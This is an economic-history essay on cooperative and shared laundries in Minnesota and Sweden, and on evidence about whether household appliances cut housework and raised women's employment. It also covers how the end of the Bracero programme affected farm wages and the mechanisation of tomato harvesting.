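Many Midwestern farmers jointly owned creameries that made butter from their cream. These creameries already had boilers and engines, and farmers drove to them regularly. Hanson's *A Successful Rural Cooperative Laundry*, written for the US Department of Agriculture in 1915, describes how a creamery in Chatfield, Minnesota, added a laundry. The creamery's secretary got the idea from its butter maker, who had converted a discarded churn to wash his own clothes in about 1903. In 1912 the creamery put $2,000 of undistributed profits into an extension, and the laundry opened that December.

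A separate company with the same officers as the creamery ran the laundry. It sold shares at $5 each to 224 people, who each had one vote regardless of how many shares they held. Townspeople owned about 30% of the stock. The company paid the creamery $10 a month in rent and about $15 for heat and power. Farmers brought their dirty clothes with the cream and collected them on the next trip, so nobody had to send drivers round the farms. The creamery deducted the laundry bill from their monthly cream cheques, so nobody had to chase payments.

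Washing cost 5 cents a pound, including machine ironing of sheets and other flat pieces. The average family spent $1.05 a week and got 10% back as a rebate. Even before the rebate, that was near the bottom of the range that families in northern cities had paid around 1905. One farm wife reported that using the laundry freed two days of her week. Even if she had spent only ten hours washing and ironing on those days, she would have paid about 9 cents per hour saved, while the laundry paid most of its own women workers 15 cents an hour.

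The laundry was far from full in its first two years, even though it looked like a bargain. Its machines could handle $400 worth of work a week. In 1914 it took in $5,856, or about $113 a week, 28% of capacity. At $1.05 per family, that is about 107 washes a week, less than half the number of shareholders. A happy customer complained that some of her neighbours sent only part of their clothes, and others none, because of "the foolish idea that they are economizing".

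The accounts were also tight. Wages took 78 cents of every dollar in 1914, and the dividend, the rebate and running expenses used up exactly what was left. The equipment had cost $3,000, so if it lasted ten years the company needed to set aside $300 a year to replace it. Running expenses were only $531, and about $300 of that went to rent, heat and power, which left too little for such a reserve. The members could have paid for one by giving up half of their rebate, so the business was viable but had little room for a bad year.

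According to Hayden, the campaigner Ethel Puffer Howes visited the laundry in about 1923, so it seems to have lasted at least ten years. It is unclear when and why it closed. The evidence on Wisconsin is even weaker. Glaze (2013) writes that Midwestern cheese and dairy companies often set up such cooperatives, and that the Wisconsin advice columnist Nellie Kedzie Jones urged a young woman to press her local cheese factory for one. This is good evidence that farm families knew about the idea, but it isn't enough to estimate how many of these laundries opened or how long they usually lasted, so any explanation of why creamery laundries disappeared is partly a guess.

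### The Swedish laundry room

In 1948 fewer than 1% of Swedish households owned a washing machine. Rosén (2008), in *Rational Solution to the Laundry Issue*, quotes a campaigner describing countrywomen rinsing clothes through a hole in the ice. A government commission estimated that households spent about 225 million hours a year on laundry, and it wanted to free some of that time for paid work.

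The Swedish government first tried something close to the Chatfield model. From 1939 it offered to pay up to a quarter of the cost of premises and equipment for cooperative laundries in the countryside, and state-funded domestic advisers travelled around explaining how to start one. It gave grants to 103 cooperatives between 1940 and 1948, then switched to loans, which covered up to 80% of the initial cost and were also available in towns. Rosén finds that the cooperative laundries were still fairly short-lived, and that few continued in the same form after the last loan scheme ended in 1967.

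The *tvättstuga*, a laundry room in or near a block of flats, did much better. HSB, a cooperative housing association, built some in the early 1920s, and they became standard in new blocks during the 1940s and 1950s. Residents book a time and do their own washing. They pay nothing per load, because the cost is part of their rent or monthly fee. By the 1960s about 90% of households in blocks of flats could use one.

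Housing policy helped, but its timing suggests it wasn't the only cause. Between 1948 and 1951 the state provided 8 million kronor in housing credit for laundry rooms in residential buildings, nearly three times what it lent to cooperative laundries. But until 1957 the rules didn't cover the machines, and housing companies installed them anyway. Rosén thinks they expected a laundry room to attract tenants. Large municipal and cooperative companies were building whole districts at once, so one decision could provide machines for hundreds of families without any of them having to recruit their neighbours.

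Swedish machine makers also had good reason to support shared laundries, because the only washing machines on the Swedish market in the 1940s were large ones, meant for loads of more than 20 kilograms. The manufacturer Calor advertised its help in forming laundry cooperatives and published a guide to starting one. One of its engineers drew up plans for the government's commission, and one of its co-owners sat on it. Electrolux's *A uniquely Swedish way of washing your clothes* describes how the company bought a maker of large machines in 1944 and supplied laundry rooms during the building boom that followed.

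A liking for collective living does not fully explain Sweden's shared laundry rooms. Hemgården, a Swedish apartment building whose staff cooked, cleaned and did the laundry for all the tenants, went bankrupt around the time of the First World War, according to Vestbro's *Collective Housing in Sweden*. The next tenants put kitchens in their flats. The laundry room required less of people than Hemgården or Peirce's society did, because residents shared only the machines and each household still did its own work. Usually a woman did it, and a Swedish time-use study published in 2003 found that laundry was still the most unequally divided household chore. The laundry room saved a great deal of labour but did little for Peirce's other aim, which was to get women paid.

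### Politics, husbands and privacy

Cowan, in *More Work for Mother*, contends that industrialisation changed housework less completely than other work, and in a different way. One proposed reason is that Americans disliked anything that looked socialist. This fits the 1920s reasonably well, since Hayden documents how anti-communist campaigners attacked women's organisations and cooperatives during and after the Red Scare that followed the First World War. It fits the earlier cases badly, because the Cambridge society described its plan in business terms, as a way to bring capital and the division of labour into the home. Chatfield's farmers already owned a creamery together, and when their club voted on the laundry, men and women were overwhelmingly in favour.

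Opposition from husbands is a better-supported explanation in Cambridge, where they controlled the money and formally ended the experiment. But husbands didn't object everywhere. One Chatfield customer wrote that the men were proud to milk a few extra cows to cover the bill, though her letter appeared in an article promoting the laundry, so it probably came from one of the happier families. And because Cambridge was a single society of 40 households, we can't tell whether the husbands there shut down a good business or just declined to rescue a weak one.

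A wish for privacy alone can't explain the failures, because so many families used commercial laundries. Some people may have minded neighbours seeing their linen more than strangers seeing it, but I know of no good evidence for this.

 The Swedish laundry room avoided the problem, because each household had booked its own time.

### Customers, competitors and advertisers

Commercial laundries were a more practical obstacle in towns because they did the same washing without asking customers to buy shares or attend meetings. Peirce also wanted to pay her workers well but, as Hayden points out, she had to undersell every laundry, bakery and grocer in the neighbourhood. This doesn't apply to farm districts, which had no power laundries nearby. Chatfield's idle machines suggest that too few rural families were willing to pay, at least at first.

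A cooperative with few members is also vulnerable to any rise in costs. The New Inquiry's *Cooperative Kitchens of Yesteryear* describes a cooperative kitchen in Carthage, Missouri, that ran successfully for four years, until a drought pushed up food prices. The kitchen raised its charges, families went back to eating at home, and it closed. A laundry didn't have to buy food, but it had to pay for a superintendent and a building, so each family that left would have increased the cost for the others.

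By the 1930s, farm families could choose a home washing machine instead. Greeney links the spread of these machines in that decade to consumer credit and federal support for rural electrification. The machines could have taken customers from any creamery laundries still open, but we can't check this without the laundries' closing dates.

Hayden puts much of the blame on appliance makers, which had a lot of money for advertising. Her best example is the magazine *Woman's Home Companion*. In 1923 it ran a contest for the best plan for "cooperative home service", and Howes wrote articles in it warning that a washing machine wouldn't sort the laundry or hang it out. In 1927 the magazine suggested that women form groups to buy electric appliances. A year later it advised them to buy nationally advertised goods, and it never again gave editorial support to cooperatives in which women did the work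 together. This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that advertisers dictated the change. Advertising for electric washers also can't have hurt the Cambridge society, which closed 36 years before the machines went on sale.

### Who gains from a shared machine

The advertisers' preference makes economic sense. Swedish industry guidelines recommend at least two washing machines for every 35 flats, while manufacturers would sell 35 if each flat had its own. Shared machines are sturdier and more expensive, but with only two for 35 flats, each would have to cost 17.5 times as much as a household model to bring in the same revenue. Heavy use may mean they need replacing sooner, which would narrow the revenue gap.

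American dealers had a further reason to prefer selling each family its own machine. They relied on large margins to pay for selling in people's homes, and a salesman who persuaded five families to share a machine would have earned only one commission. No one earned a comparable margin by organising a shared laundry.

Families would have saved only a modest amount by sharing a washer. An average washer cost $113 in 1929, or about 22 cents a week over ten years. If five families had shared one, each with its own washday, each would have saved about 17 cents a week. If carrying the clothes and settling disputes had taken each family an extra half hour a week, the saving would have been about 35 cents per hour of extra work. At the 1940 price of $73, it would have been only 22 cents. Cheaper machines therefore weakened the case for sharing, as did rising wages, which made people's time more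 valuable.

Somebody also had to organise the laundry. Peirce's plan had members of the laundry committee take turns supervising the laundresses without pay. In Chatfield the creamery's secretary managed the laundry, which was a small addition to an existing job. Swedish landlords hired people to maintain the machines and spread the cost across all the flats. This spared residents most of the organising, but they still had to get along. Footnote Press' *Swedes in a spin* describes clogged lint filters, spilled detergent and the angry notes that neighbours leave one another.

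In Lund, the council's housing company grew so tired of feuds over laundry rooms that in 1998 it began closing the rooms and putting machines in flats. Ten years later, many tenants wanted the rooms back, according to The Local's *Tenants pine for laundry room feuds* (2008). Lund University's *Swedens communal laundry room save resources and tenants money* quotes Tullia Jack's argument that if every household had its own appliances, the stock of machines and the resulting waste would grow quickly. A household choosing a machine has little reason to consider this benefit of sharing.

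Swedish developers have nevertheless been moving towards private machines. The country's six largest developers had 136 projects for cooperatively owned blocks under way from 2012, and no project relied only on a shared laundry room. In 79% of them, the only washing machines were in the flats.

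## What household appliances did to housework and paid work

Appliance makers and women's magazines promised housewives that appliances would save them many hours a week. Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner (2024), in *The Household Equipment Revolution*, cite a 1920 *Ladies' Home Journal* article that put the saving at 18.5 hours a week for a family of four. Americans later bought millions of these machines, but the sales don't show that anyone ended up with more free time, because a family might buy a washing machine to make the work less tiring or the clothes cleaner.

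Appliances could save a lot of time on a single load of washing. In 1945–46 the Rural Electrification Administration, a US government agency, studied 12 farm wives doing laundry with and without electrical equipment. One of them, Mrs Verett, whose times Econlife reports, saved about six hours on washing and ironing a 38-pound load and walked 665 feet instead of more than a mile. But Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) mention in a footnote to *Engines of Liberation* that she already had a gas-powered washing machine before the electrical equipment arrived. She gained an electric washer, a dryer, an electric iron, running water and a water heater, so the plumbing and the dryer probably account for much of the saving.

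### Cowan's argument

In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, Cowan (1976) studied middle-class American women between the wars, mostly through the magazines they read. She argued that appliances made some chores quicker, but that the housewife's job grew to fill the time saved. She later expanded the argument in *More Work for Mother*.

Housewives' work grew partly because they lost help. Before the First World War, magazine illustrations of housework usually showed servants, and by the end of the 1920s they showed the housewife. Household servants fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. Unmarried daughters and aunts, who had helped without pay, were finding jobs in town. Housewives also took over work that laundries and delivery services had done.

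These figures imply one servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920, so most families can't have lost a full-time servant. The argument works better for laundry, because even some very poor households hired a laundress when the wife was disabled or had a full-time job, according to Cowan's later article *Less Work For Mother?* in Invention & Technology.

New tasks and higher standards also took up time. Mothers were now supposed to sterilise bottles, weigh their babies and drive their children to music lessons. Families probably changed their sheets and underwear more often, although Cowan concedes she can't prove it. Shops also stopped delivering. The later article quotes a 1974 estimate that women spent about one working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. That change alone would have used up around six hours a week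 of any time saved.

Cowan also cites studies in which town wives did more housework than farm wives, even though they were more likely to have electricity and other conveniences. In a 1928 study in Oregon, town wives did 63.4 hours a week and farm wives did 61. Just after the Second World War, researchers at Bryn Mawr College found a much wider gap, with about 81 hours in large cities and 61 on farms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because farm wives often had farm work to do, which left them less time for the house.

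### Counting the hours

The best-known evidence for Cowan's view is Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), which compared fifty years of time diaries. Women with jobs did less housework than women had done in the 1920s, but women without jobs did just as much, averaging 53 hours a week over the whole period.

Women without jobs in 1970 were a different group from women without jobs in 1925. Mothers with small children do more housework than other women, and they were probably more likely to stay at home when others took jobs. The average for women at home could therefore have stayed at 53 hours even if a typical woman was doing less housework.

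Vanek had relied on published tables from diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected between 1924 and 1932. For *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) recovered many of the original diaries from the National Archives, compared them with recent ones, and concluded that Vanek was wrong about rural women. Another diary study, *45-Year Trends in Women’s Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure*, found that women without jobs did 16.6 fewer hours of household work a week in 2010 than in 1965, and that employed women did 6.8 fewer. Most of that decline came after Vanek's study, and the arrival of the washing machine can't explain it, since an estimated 90% of homes had one by 1958. Microwave ovens and smaller families are likelier causes.

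The answer also depends on which tasks count as housework and whose time is included. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, Ramey (2009) linked old diary studies of particular groups to modern surveys. She counted everyone's time and included shopping, household finances and care for children and the elderly. Ramey found that household work per person rose by about two hours a week over the century (described by Daminger in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*). Women's hours had fallen considerably by the early 2000s, but men's had risen.

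Greenwood and colleagues use a much narrower definition, covering only cooking, cleaning and laundry. They cite an estimate by the economist Stanley Lebergott that the average household spent 58 hours a week on this work in 1900 and 18 in 1975. The 1975 figure looks too low. A survey they mention in a footnote put housework in 1976 at 20.2 hours a week for wives with jobs and 34 for wives without, so the average across both groups could not be as low as 18. Different definitions may explain some of the gap.

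Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow if we split a housewife's time into parts:

her hours = hours per unit of work × units of work × share she does herself

The total time spent on laundry can rise even as the time per pound falls. Invention & Technology reports that housewives spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. By the 1980s, the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. If the weight quadrupled between 1925 and 1964, the time per pound fell by 73% over that period.

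The last term matters most for families that had paid someone else to do their housework. Suppose a laundress spent eight hours a week on a family's washing, until the wife bought a machine and did it herself in four. Total labour halved, but a study of housewives' diaries would show her weekly washing time rising from zero to four hours.

An economist would tend to say the extra washing was worthwhile, since families chose to do it. Cowan is more doubtful, because advertisers in the 1920s worked hard to make mothers feel guilty about a child's unironed dress. If families wash more only to keep up with their neighbours, they can all end up with more work and little benefit. But Cowan calls the advertisers' role a hypothesis, and people also enjoy clean sheets for their own sake.

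### The "engines of liberation" model

Between 1950 and 1980 the share of married American women in the workforce rose from 24.8% to 50.1%. Greenwood and colleagues argue that appliances were a major cause of the long rise in women's employment. In their model the husband always has a job, the wife does all the housework, and the couple decides whether she should have a job too. The couple's wellbeing in each period is

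μ ln m + ν ln n + (1 − μ − ν) ln l

where m is goods bought in the market, n is goods made at home, such as meals and clean clothes, l is the couple's leisure, and μ and ν are the weights they put on the first two. The logarithms mean that an hour of leisure is worth more to a couple with little of it.

Home goods (n) require equipment and housework in fixed proportions, n = min(d, ζh), where d is equipment, h is hours of housework and ζ is how much each hour can produce. New appliances raise both d and ζ, so the household gets more home goods from fewer hours. Appliance prices fall over time, and each couple chooses whether to buy now or wait. Couples with higher earnings buy first.

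The wife does the same housework whether or not she has a job, so home goods drop out of the decision. Leaving aside savings and the price of the appliances, she takes the job if

μ ln(1 + φ) > (1 − μ − ν) ln(leisure without her job ÷ leisure with it)

where φ is her pay as a fraction of her husband's. According to Greenwood and colleagues, women earned about 50% of what men did in 1890 and 60% in 1970.

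For example, suppose a husband and wife have 200 waking hours a week between them, each job takes 40 hours, and they put equal weight on market goods and leisure. She takes a job if 1 + φ is greater than the leisure ratio, so the ratio must be below 1.5 if she would earn half her husband's pay and below 1.6 if she would earn 60% of it.

| Weekly housework | Leisure without her job | Leisure with her job | Leisure ratio | At 50% of his pay | At 60% of his pay |
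|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 hours | 102 hours | 62 hours | 1.65 | Stays at home | Stays at home |
| 40 hours | 120 hours | 80 hours | 1.50 | Indifferent | Takes the job |
| 18 hours | 142 hours | 102 hours | 1.39 | Takes the job | Takes the job |

Better pay changes the decision when housework takes 40 hours, but not when it takes 58. The full model has a similar interaction. When Greenwood and colleagues put in the historical fall in appliance prices and the narrowing pay gap, women's participation in paid work rises by 51 percentage points. Falling appliance prices alone produce 28 of these points, and the narrowing pay gap alone produces 10. The other 13 appear only when both change together.

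The simulation shows that appliances could have had a large effect, but not that they did. Its main version assumes that new equipment cuts the wife's hours of housework by a fixed amount, which Cowan disputes. In that version, a couple can't buy a washing machine and then spend the saved time washing more clothes. A second version lets couples choose their equipment and hours more freely, and appliances still produce slightly more than half of the observed rise. Neither result rules out causes missing from the model, such as changing social norms or the shift from physical to office work.

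### Testing the model

Cowan had objected to this kind of theory decades earlier. Between the wars, the women most likely to own appliances were married to well-paid men, and they were the least likely to have jobs. Most of the rise in women's employment during the 1920s came from single women. But a high income makes appliances more affordable and a second wage less necessary, so this pattern doesn't isolate the effect of appliances. Appliances may also have freed daughters for paid work first, if a mother with a washing machine could manage without their help.

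A good test also has to account for reverse causation, since a wife who takes a job can more easily afford a dryer. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* does this with individual records from the 1960 and 1970 US censuses, predicting whether a married woman owned an appliance from how common it was among single women in her state. Single women's employment didn't rise during the decade, so their purchases shouldn't reflect a general move of women into work. The paper attributes about a third of the rise in married women's labor force participation during the 1960s to the spread of appliances.

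The effect is substantial, though smaller than the model's estimated share for the whole century. The method could still give a misleading result if something else, such as faster economic growth in some states, led single women to buy more appliances and married women to take jobs.

Comparisons between countries suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. In 2005, 36% of Brazilian households had a washing machine, compared with 64% in Mexico and 82% in the United States. Adamopoulou and colleagues note that households in poorer countries tend to spend more time cooking and cleaning. Women's employment has risen in many countries as appliances have spread, but incomes and schooling have also risen, and the raw trends don't separate their effects from those of appliances.

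Employment also reduces housework, which complicates any argument based on a fall in average hours. Invention & Technology reports that full-time housewives do 50 to 60 hours of housework a week and women with full-time jobs do about 35. If housewives do 55 hours and the share of women with full-time jobs rises from 25% to 50%, average housework falls from 50 hours to 45, even though the hours within each group stay the same.

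Cowan's later article is closer to the model than her reputation suggests. She argues that most women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances made a "double day" of paid work and housework physically possible. This resembles the interaction in the model, where women respond more to wages once housework is less demanding. She also gives medicine some of the credit. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles might need a month of nursing and a patient with pneumonia six months in bed, which made it hard for a mother to keep a full-time job.

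### The sewing machine

Two recent studies look at the sewing machine, an earlier household machine that cut stitching time by about 80%. Unlike the washing machine, it was widely used to earn money, both at home and in factories.

Arenas-Arroyo (2025), in *‘The Queen of Inventions’*, used old newspapers to find when Singer's first sewing machine sales agent arrived in each US county. Singer's early home model cost about $125, a quarter of a typical family's yearly income, but buyers could pay $5 down and $3 to $5 a month. Arenas-Arroyo compared changes in women's work from 1860 to 1880 between counties that agents reached earlier and those they reached later. After ten years with an agent, the share of women working as dressmakers or seamstresses was 0.3 percentage points higher, a 27% increase on a base of 1.1%. For married women the increase was 36%. Children were also slightly less likely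 to work and more likely to attend school.

The percentages are large because so few women were dressmakers to begin with. The result also covers only one occupation, so it would include women who left domestic service to sew. The census often recorded women who sewed at home for pay as "keeping house". In Boston and New York, city directories imply a 20% rise in dressmaking after ten years, while the census implies a 19% fall. Arenas-Arroyo reasonably takes this as a sign that the census misses a lot of home-based work, but two cities are too few to show how much.

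In *Liberation Technology?*, Ager and Coluccia (2026) separate the sewing machine's effect at home from its effect in factories. They studied 302 Massachusetts towns and followed about 100,000 women through the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880. They measured a town's factory exposure by the share of its 1860 employment in industries that later adopted the machine, and its home exposure by the year its first sewing-machine retailer opened. They then compared how women's lives changed in towns with more and less exposure.

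In towns with either factory use or a retailer, women from poorer households did more paid work and had fewer children. Factory use had almost no effect on wealthier women, but when a retailer opened, they did less paid work, married more and had more children. Ager and Coluccia attribute this to the stigma against women working outside the home and the lack of respectable office jobs. Towns with retailers also had more women's clubs, especially where more of the women were affluent, which suggests that women spent some of the saved time on civic life.

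The sewing machine created jobs as well as shortening chores, so saved time isn't the only explanation for the rise in poorer women's paid work. Even in towns with retailers, the increase came largely from industries that used sewing machines. Wealthier women are a better test of what a household machine does when it saves women time but doesn't lead to jobs they find acceptable, and their paid work fell.

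## The tomato harvester and the end of the Bracero programme

Farm work is a better test of induced innovation than household chores, because nobody pays a wage for chores that could rise. At the end of 1964, the US government stopped admitting the Mexican seasonal workers, known as braceros, on whom many American farms relied. Growers had to find other workers, buy machines or grow less. Their choices, and those of inventors, are some of the best evidence on whether a shortage of labour leads to automation.

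### The Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico let American employers hire Mexican labourers, known as braceros, on temporary contracts. The early braceros also worked on railways and in mines, but after the Second World War nearly all of them worked on farms, usually for six weeks to six months. Their number peaked at about 460,000 in 1956. Employers paid their wages and covered their housing and travel, so *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) describes the programme as a relaxation of the limits on whom farmers could hire rather than a subsidy.

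Opponents argued that braceros held down the pay of American farm workers, and President Kennedy agreed. In March 1962 his administration sharply raised the wage that farmers had to offer braceros, and the programme expired at the end of 1964. Its opponents expected supply and demand to then raise American workers' pay, and one sociologist had told Congress that extending the programme amounted to repealing the law of gravity.

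It is normally hard to tell whether expensive labour led farmers to buy machines or whether machines changed what labour cost. The end of the programme offers a natural experiment, because a political decision removed the workers and some states and crops lost far more of them than others. In the six most exposed states, which included California and Texas, braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers in the late 1950s. Another 23 states had none in 1955. Members of Congress from the most exposed states supported the programme to the end, which suggests that growers had not stopped defending it because they already had machines. If they had, the experiment would be a poor one.

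### Wages and jobs

Clemens and colleagues collected monthly counts of seasonal workers and quarterly farm wages from government archives. They measured each state's exposure by the share of its seasonal workers who were Mexican in 1955, and compared how wages changed after 1964 in more and less exposed states. Their model implies that wages in a state where braceros had been 30% of the workforce should have risen by about 12% if farmers changed nothing else, and by about 3% if farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used.

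Wages didn't rise by either amount. The main estimate implies that hourly pay in such a state fell by about 1% relative to states without braceros, with a margin of error from a 4% fall to a 1.6% rise. Farm wages rose in California after 1964, which the Secretary of Labor credited to the end of the programme, but they rose just as fast in the rest of the country.

The result for jobs is much less exact. A state that had relied on braceros for 30% of its workers would have needed about 43% more American workers to replace them all. The estimate is a 12% fall in American workers, with a margin of error from a 36% fall to a 22% rise. Americans could therefore have taken up to about half of the braceros' jobs without the study detecting it. Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main results in *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*,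 but also argued that the intervals are too wide to establish an effect of exactly zero.

Kaestner (2020) goes further in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, calling the conclusion "tentative at best" because of problems in the data. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020) reply in *Comment on Kaestner, "Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms"* that Kaestner did no reanalysis, although their data and code were public, and overlooked checks already in their original paper. Unless the old farm surveys are badly wrong, the evidence against a large rise in wages is fairly strong, but the evidence about jobs is weaker.

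Growers also don't seem to have kept many of the same workers illegally. Mexican government records show that over 99% of the braceros who left for the United States in 1963 and 1964 went home, and border arrests barely rose in the next few years.

When a machine is already on sale, employers can lose a third of their workers without paying the others more. In an invented example, a district has 1,000 acres of tomatoes. Picking by hand takes ten workers per 100 acres, picking by machine takes five, and at the going wage the two methods cost the same. With 80 workers, growers can pick 600 acres by hand and 400 by machine. If 20 workers leave, they can pick 200 acres by hand and 800 by machine. They still harvest every acre, and an extra worker is worth no more to them than before, so they have no reason to raise pay. Wages would start to rise only if the district had fewer than 50 workers,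 because growers would then have no hand-picked acres left to switch to machines.

### A tomato bred for a machine

Tomato picking employed more braceros than any other farm activity, and it was hard to mechanise. Science for the People, a magazine of radical scientists, explained that a hand picker can leave green fruit for later, but a harvester goes through the field only once and has to take everything. The machine cuts and lifts the whole vine, then separates the tomatoes from it. It therefore needs tomatoes that ripen together, come off the vine easily and survive the handling.

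Jack Hanna, a vegetable researcher at the University of California, Davis, began breeding tomatoes like this in 1942, the year the first braceros arrived. According to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*, the agricultural engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him seven years later to build the harvester, and a team at Michigan State University worked on one too. In 1959 the Davis researchers persuaded a California manufacturer, Blackwelder, to commercialise their design. Growers began using the machine and the new tomato in 1962.

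The end of the Bracero programme can't have prompted the invention of the harvester, which began 22 years earlier. The university had an advantage over a private developer because it could work on the machine and the tomato at the same time. The harvester was of little use without a tough tomato that ripened all at once, and growers who picked by hand had no particular reason to want one. A machinery company working alone would have had to develop the harvester without knowing whether anyone else would breed the right plant.

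Few growers bought the harvester at first, even though it roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest. By 1963, according to UC Davis' *tomato harvester*, rumours that the programme would end had made the industry fear losing 80% of its pickers. Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) reports that 232 machines harvested about a quarter of California's crop in 1965, and that by 1970 machines harvested 95% of the state's processing tomatoes, the kind used for canning and sauces.

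Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since the machine was new and still improving. Clemens and colleagues compare California with Ohio, the only other state for which they found figures. Ohio had employed almost no braceros, and its growers didn't switch to the harvester as quickly. A comparison of two states is weak evidence, but together with the timing in California it suggests that the labour shortage brought adoption forward by years.

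### Crops with and without a machine

Cotton growers had machines even earlier. Commercial-scale mechanical picking had been technically possible since the 1920s, but it took another two decades to become practical. Breeders had to develop taller plants whose bolls opened at the same time, chemists had to find ways to kill weeds that would otherwise end up in the cotton, and ginners had to learn to clean what the machines picked. Machines harvested 8% of the main type of American cotton in 1950 and 78% in 1964. So most of the switch happened while braceros were still available, although Clemens and colleagues find that growers switched faster where there were fewer braceros.

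Sugar beet growers already harvested by machine, but most still hired people to thin and weed the young plants. Machines for this work had existed for twenty years but had worked badly until breeders produced seed that didn't grow in clumps. In 1964 the president of the sugar beet technologists' society told members that mechanisation "must be pushed with all speed" because the braceros were about to leave.

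No comparable machine existed for lettuce, strawberries, asparagus and several other crops. The table combines Clemens and colleagues' findings on output with patent counts from San's *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2021). The last column compares states that had used many braceros with states that had used few or none.

| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal labour, 1964 | Machine available in 1964 | Harvesting patents, 1948–64 | Harvesting patents, 1965–85 | Relative output after the programme |
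|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 3.7% | Yes | 494 | 278 | Small, brief fall |
| Tomatoes | 26.2% | Yes | 26 | 95 | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | 19.9% | Partly | 63 | 54 | Larger, longer fall |
| Lettuce | 55.3% | No | 9 | 16 | Large, lasting fall |
| Celery | 32.4% | No | 8 | 12 | Large, lasting fall |
| Cucumbers | 27.4% | No | 11 | 28 | Large, lasting fall |
| Asparagus | 19.0% | No | 12 | 39 | Large, lasting fall |
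| Strawberries | 13.8% | No | 12 | 25 | Large, lasting fall |
| Citrus | 21.6% | No | 42 | 159 | Fall from 1962 |

Lettuce growers lost over half of their seasonal labour. They cut the heads less selectively and used more machinery to pack them, but mostly they grew less lettuce in the states that had depended on braceros. Even with tomatoes, the harvester was too rough for the fifth of the crop that people bought fresh.

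### What inventors did

The theory of induced innovation is mainly about the invention of new machines rather than the adoption of those already on the market. San studied invention by searching the full text of American patents on harvesting and mowing machines for the names of 16 crops. He assigned each patent to the first crop it mentioned, then compared how the number of patents changed after 1964 for crops that had relied more on foreign workers and crops that had relied less on them.

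For each additional percentage point in the foreign share of its labour in 1964, a crop had about 3.3% more patents a year after the programme ended. Foreign shares in the sample typically differed by 16 points between crops, a gap that would have given the crop with the higher share about three more patents a year, compared with an average of four. The effect peaked after three or four years and lasted for at least fifteen. San thinks it started quickly because some inventors had designs nearly ready, and lasted because others began new work.

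Across all 16 crops there were about 65 harvesting patents a year both before and after 1964. Inventors seem to have changed which crops they worked on without producing more patents overall. Much of the decline in other crops came from cotton, where patents fell from 29 a year to 13. Since machines already picked most of the cotton by 1964, inventors may have turned away from it for reasons unrelated to the braceros. Grapes don't fit the pattern, because foreigners did only 3% of the seasonal work, yet the total number of patents rose from 13 to 124.

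With so few crops, oddities like these matter. But San's estimate holds up under several checks. It rises to 4.9% when he allows for each crop's existing trend. It also stays positive when he predicts each crop's reliance on foreign labour from its growers' distance from Mexico, which shouldn't affect invention after 1964 in any other obvious way.

San also tested whether inventors were trying to save labour. Inventors rarely state this aim in their patents in words that a computer can find. For example, a grape harvester patent granted in 1973 doesn't contain the words "labor", "work" or "job". So San used a 1963 California report that listed the hours each crop needed for each task. Harvesting took half of the hours on average, and the effect for harvesting was 3.1% per percentage point of foreign labour. Cultivating took about a quarter of the hours, and the effect was 0.9%. Working the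 soil took about 15%, and the effect was slightly negative. Neither of the last two effects is clearly different from zero. We would expect this pattern if inventors focused on the tasks with the highest labour costs.

A labour shortage can make more people try to solve a problem without making it easier to solve, so more patents didn't always lead to usable machines. Asparagus patents more than tripled and citrus patents nearly quadrupled, yet in 2019 American growers still picked nearly all fresh fruit and vegetables by hand, according to *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* (Charlton, Taylor and colleagues, 2019).

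### Who gained and who lost

San finds in farm census data from 1950 to 1982 that land in counties that grew the exposed crops lost value relative to land in other counties in the same group of states, and didn't recover. If the new machines had been better than cheap labour, farms that had used braceros should have kept or gained value. The loss supports the sceptical view that scarce labour makes producers choose a different technology without making them better off. The braceros also lost their jobs, and American farm workers' pay did not measurably rise. But land values don't measure the effects on people who don't own farms, including people who buy tomatoes.

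Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated the gains and losses from the tomato harvester. They put society's gross return on the money spent developing it at around 1,000%, before subtracting the wages that displaced pickers lost. They concluded that the return would still have been highly favourable if someone had compensated the pickers, but nobody did, and the pickers had no union to demand it.

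Such a high figure depends on what growers would have done without the harvester. Most of them preferred braceros to the machine while they had the choice, so it can't have saved them much at bracero wages, although early models were also unreliable, which may partly explain their preference. Part of the return probably arose only because the braceros had left. The losses are uncertain too. Charlton and colleagues point out that the harvester created work in processing plants and at other stages of production, and they consider its overall effect on farm labour unknown.

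Farm workers' organisations had little doubt that workers had lost out from mechanisation. *No Hands Touch the Land*, an essay by the California Agrarian Action Project in Science for the People, quoted a Berkeley economist who said that mechanisation had shortened the working year and made welfare payments a regular part of many farm families' lives. The United Farm Workers took its case to the regents, the university's governing board. In *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, published in The Nation, the union said that it didn't oppose mechanisation and that the university had done "a very good half of the job".

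In 1979 the Agrarian Action Project and a group of farm workers sued the university, alleging that its research on mechanisation favoured large agricultural businesses at the expense of small farmers and consumers (*California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, 1989). They relied partly on the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for agricultural research. In 1987 a trial judge ordered the university to give priority to the needs of small family farms. The university's lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that no court had read the law this way in a hundred years, and that such interference would politicise research (*UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*). The California Court of Appeal reversed the order in 1989.

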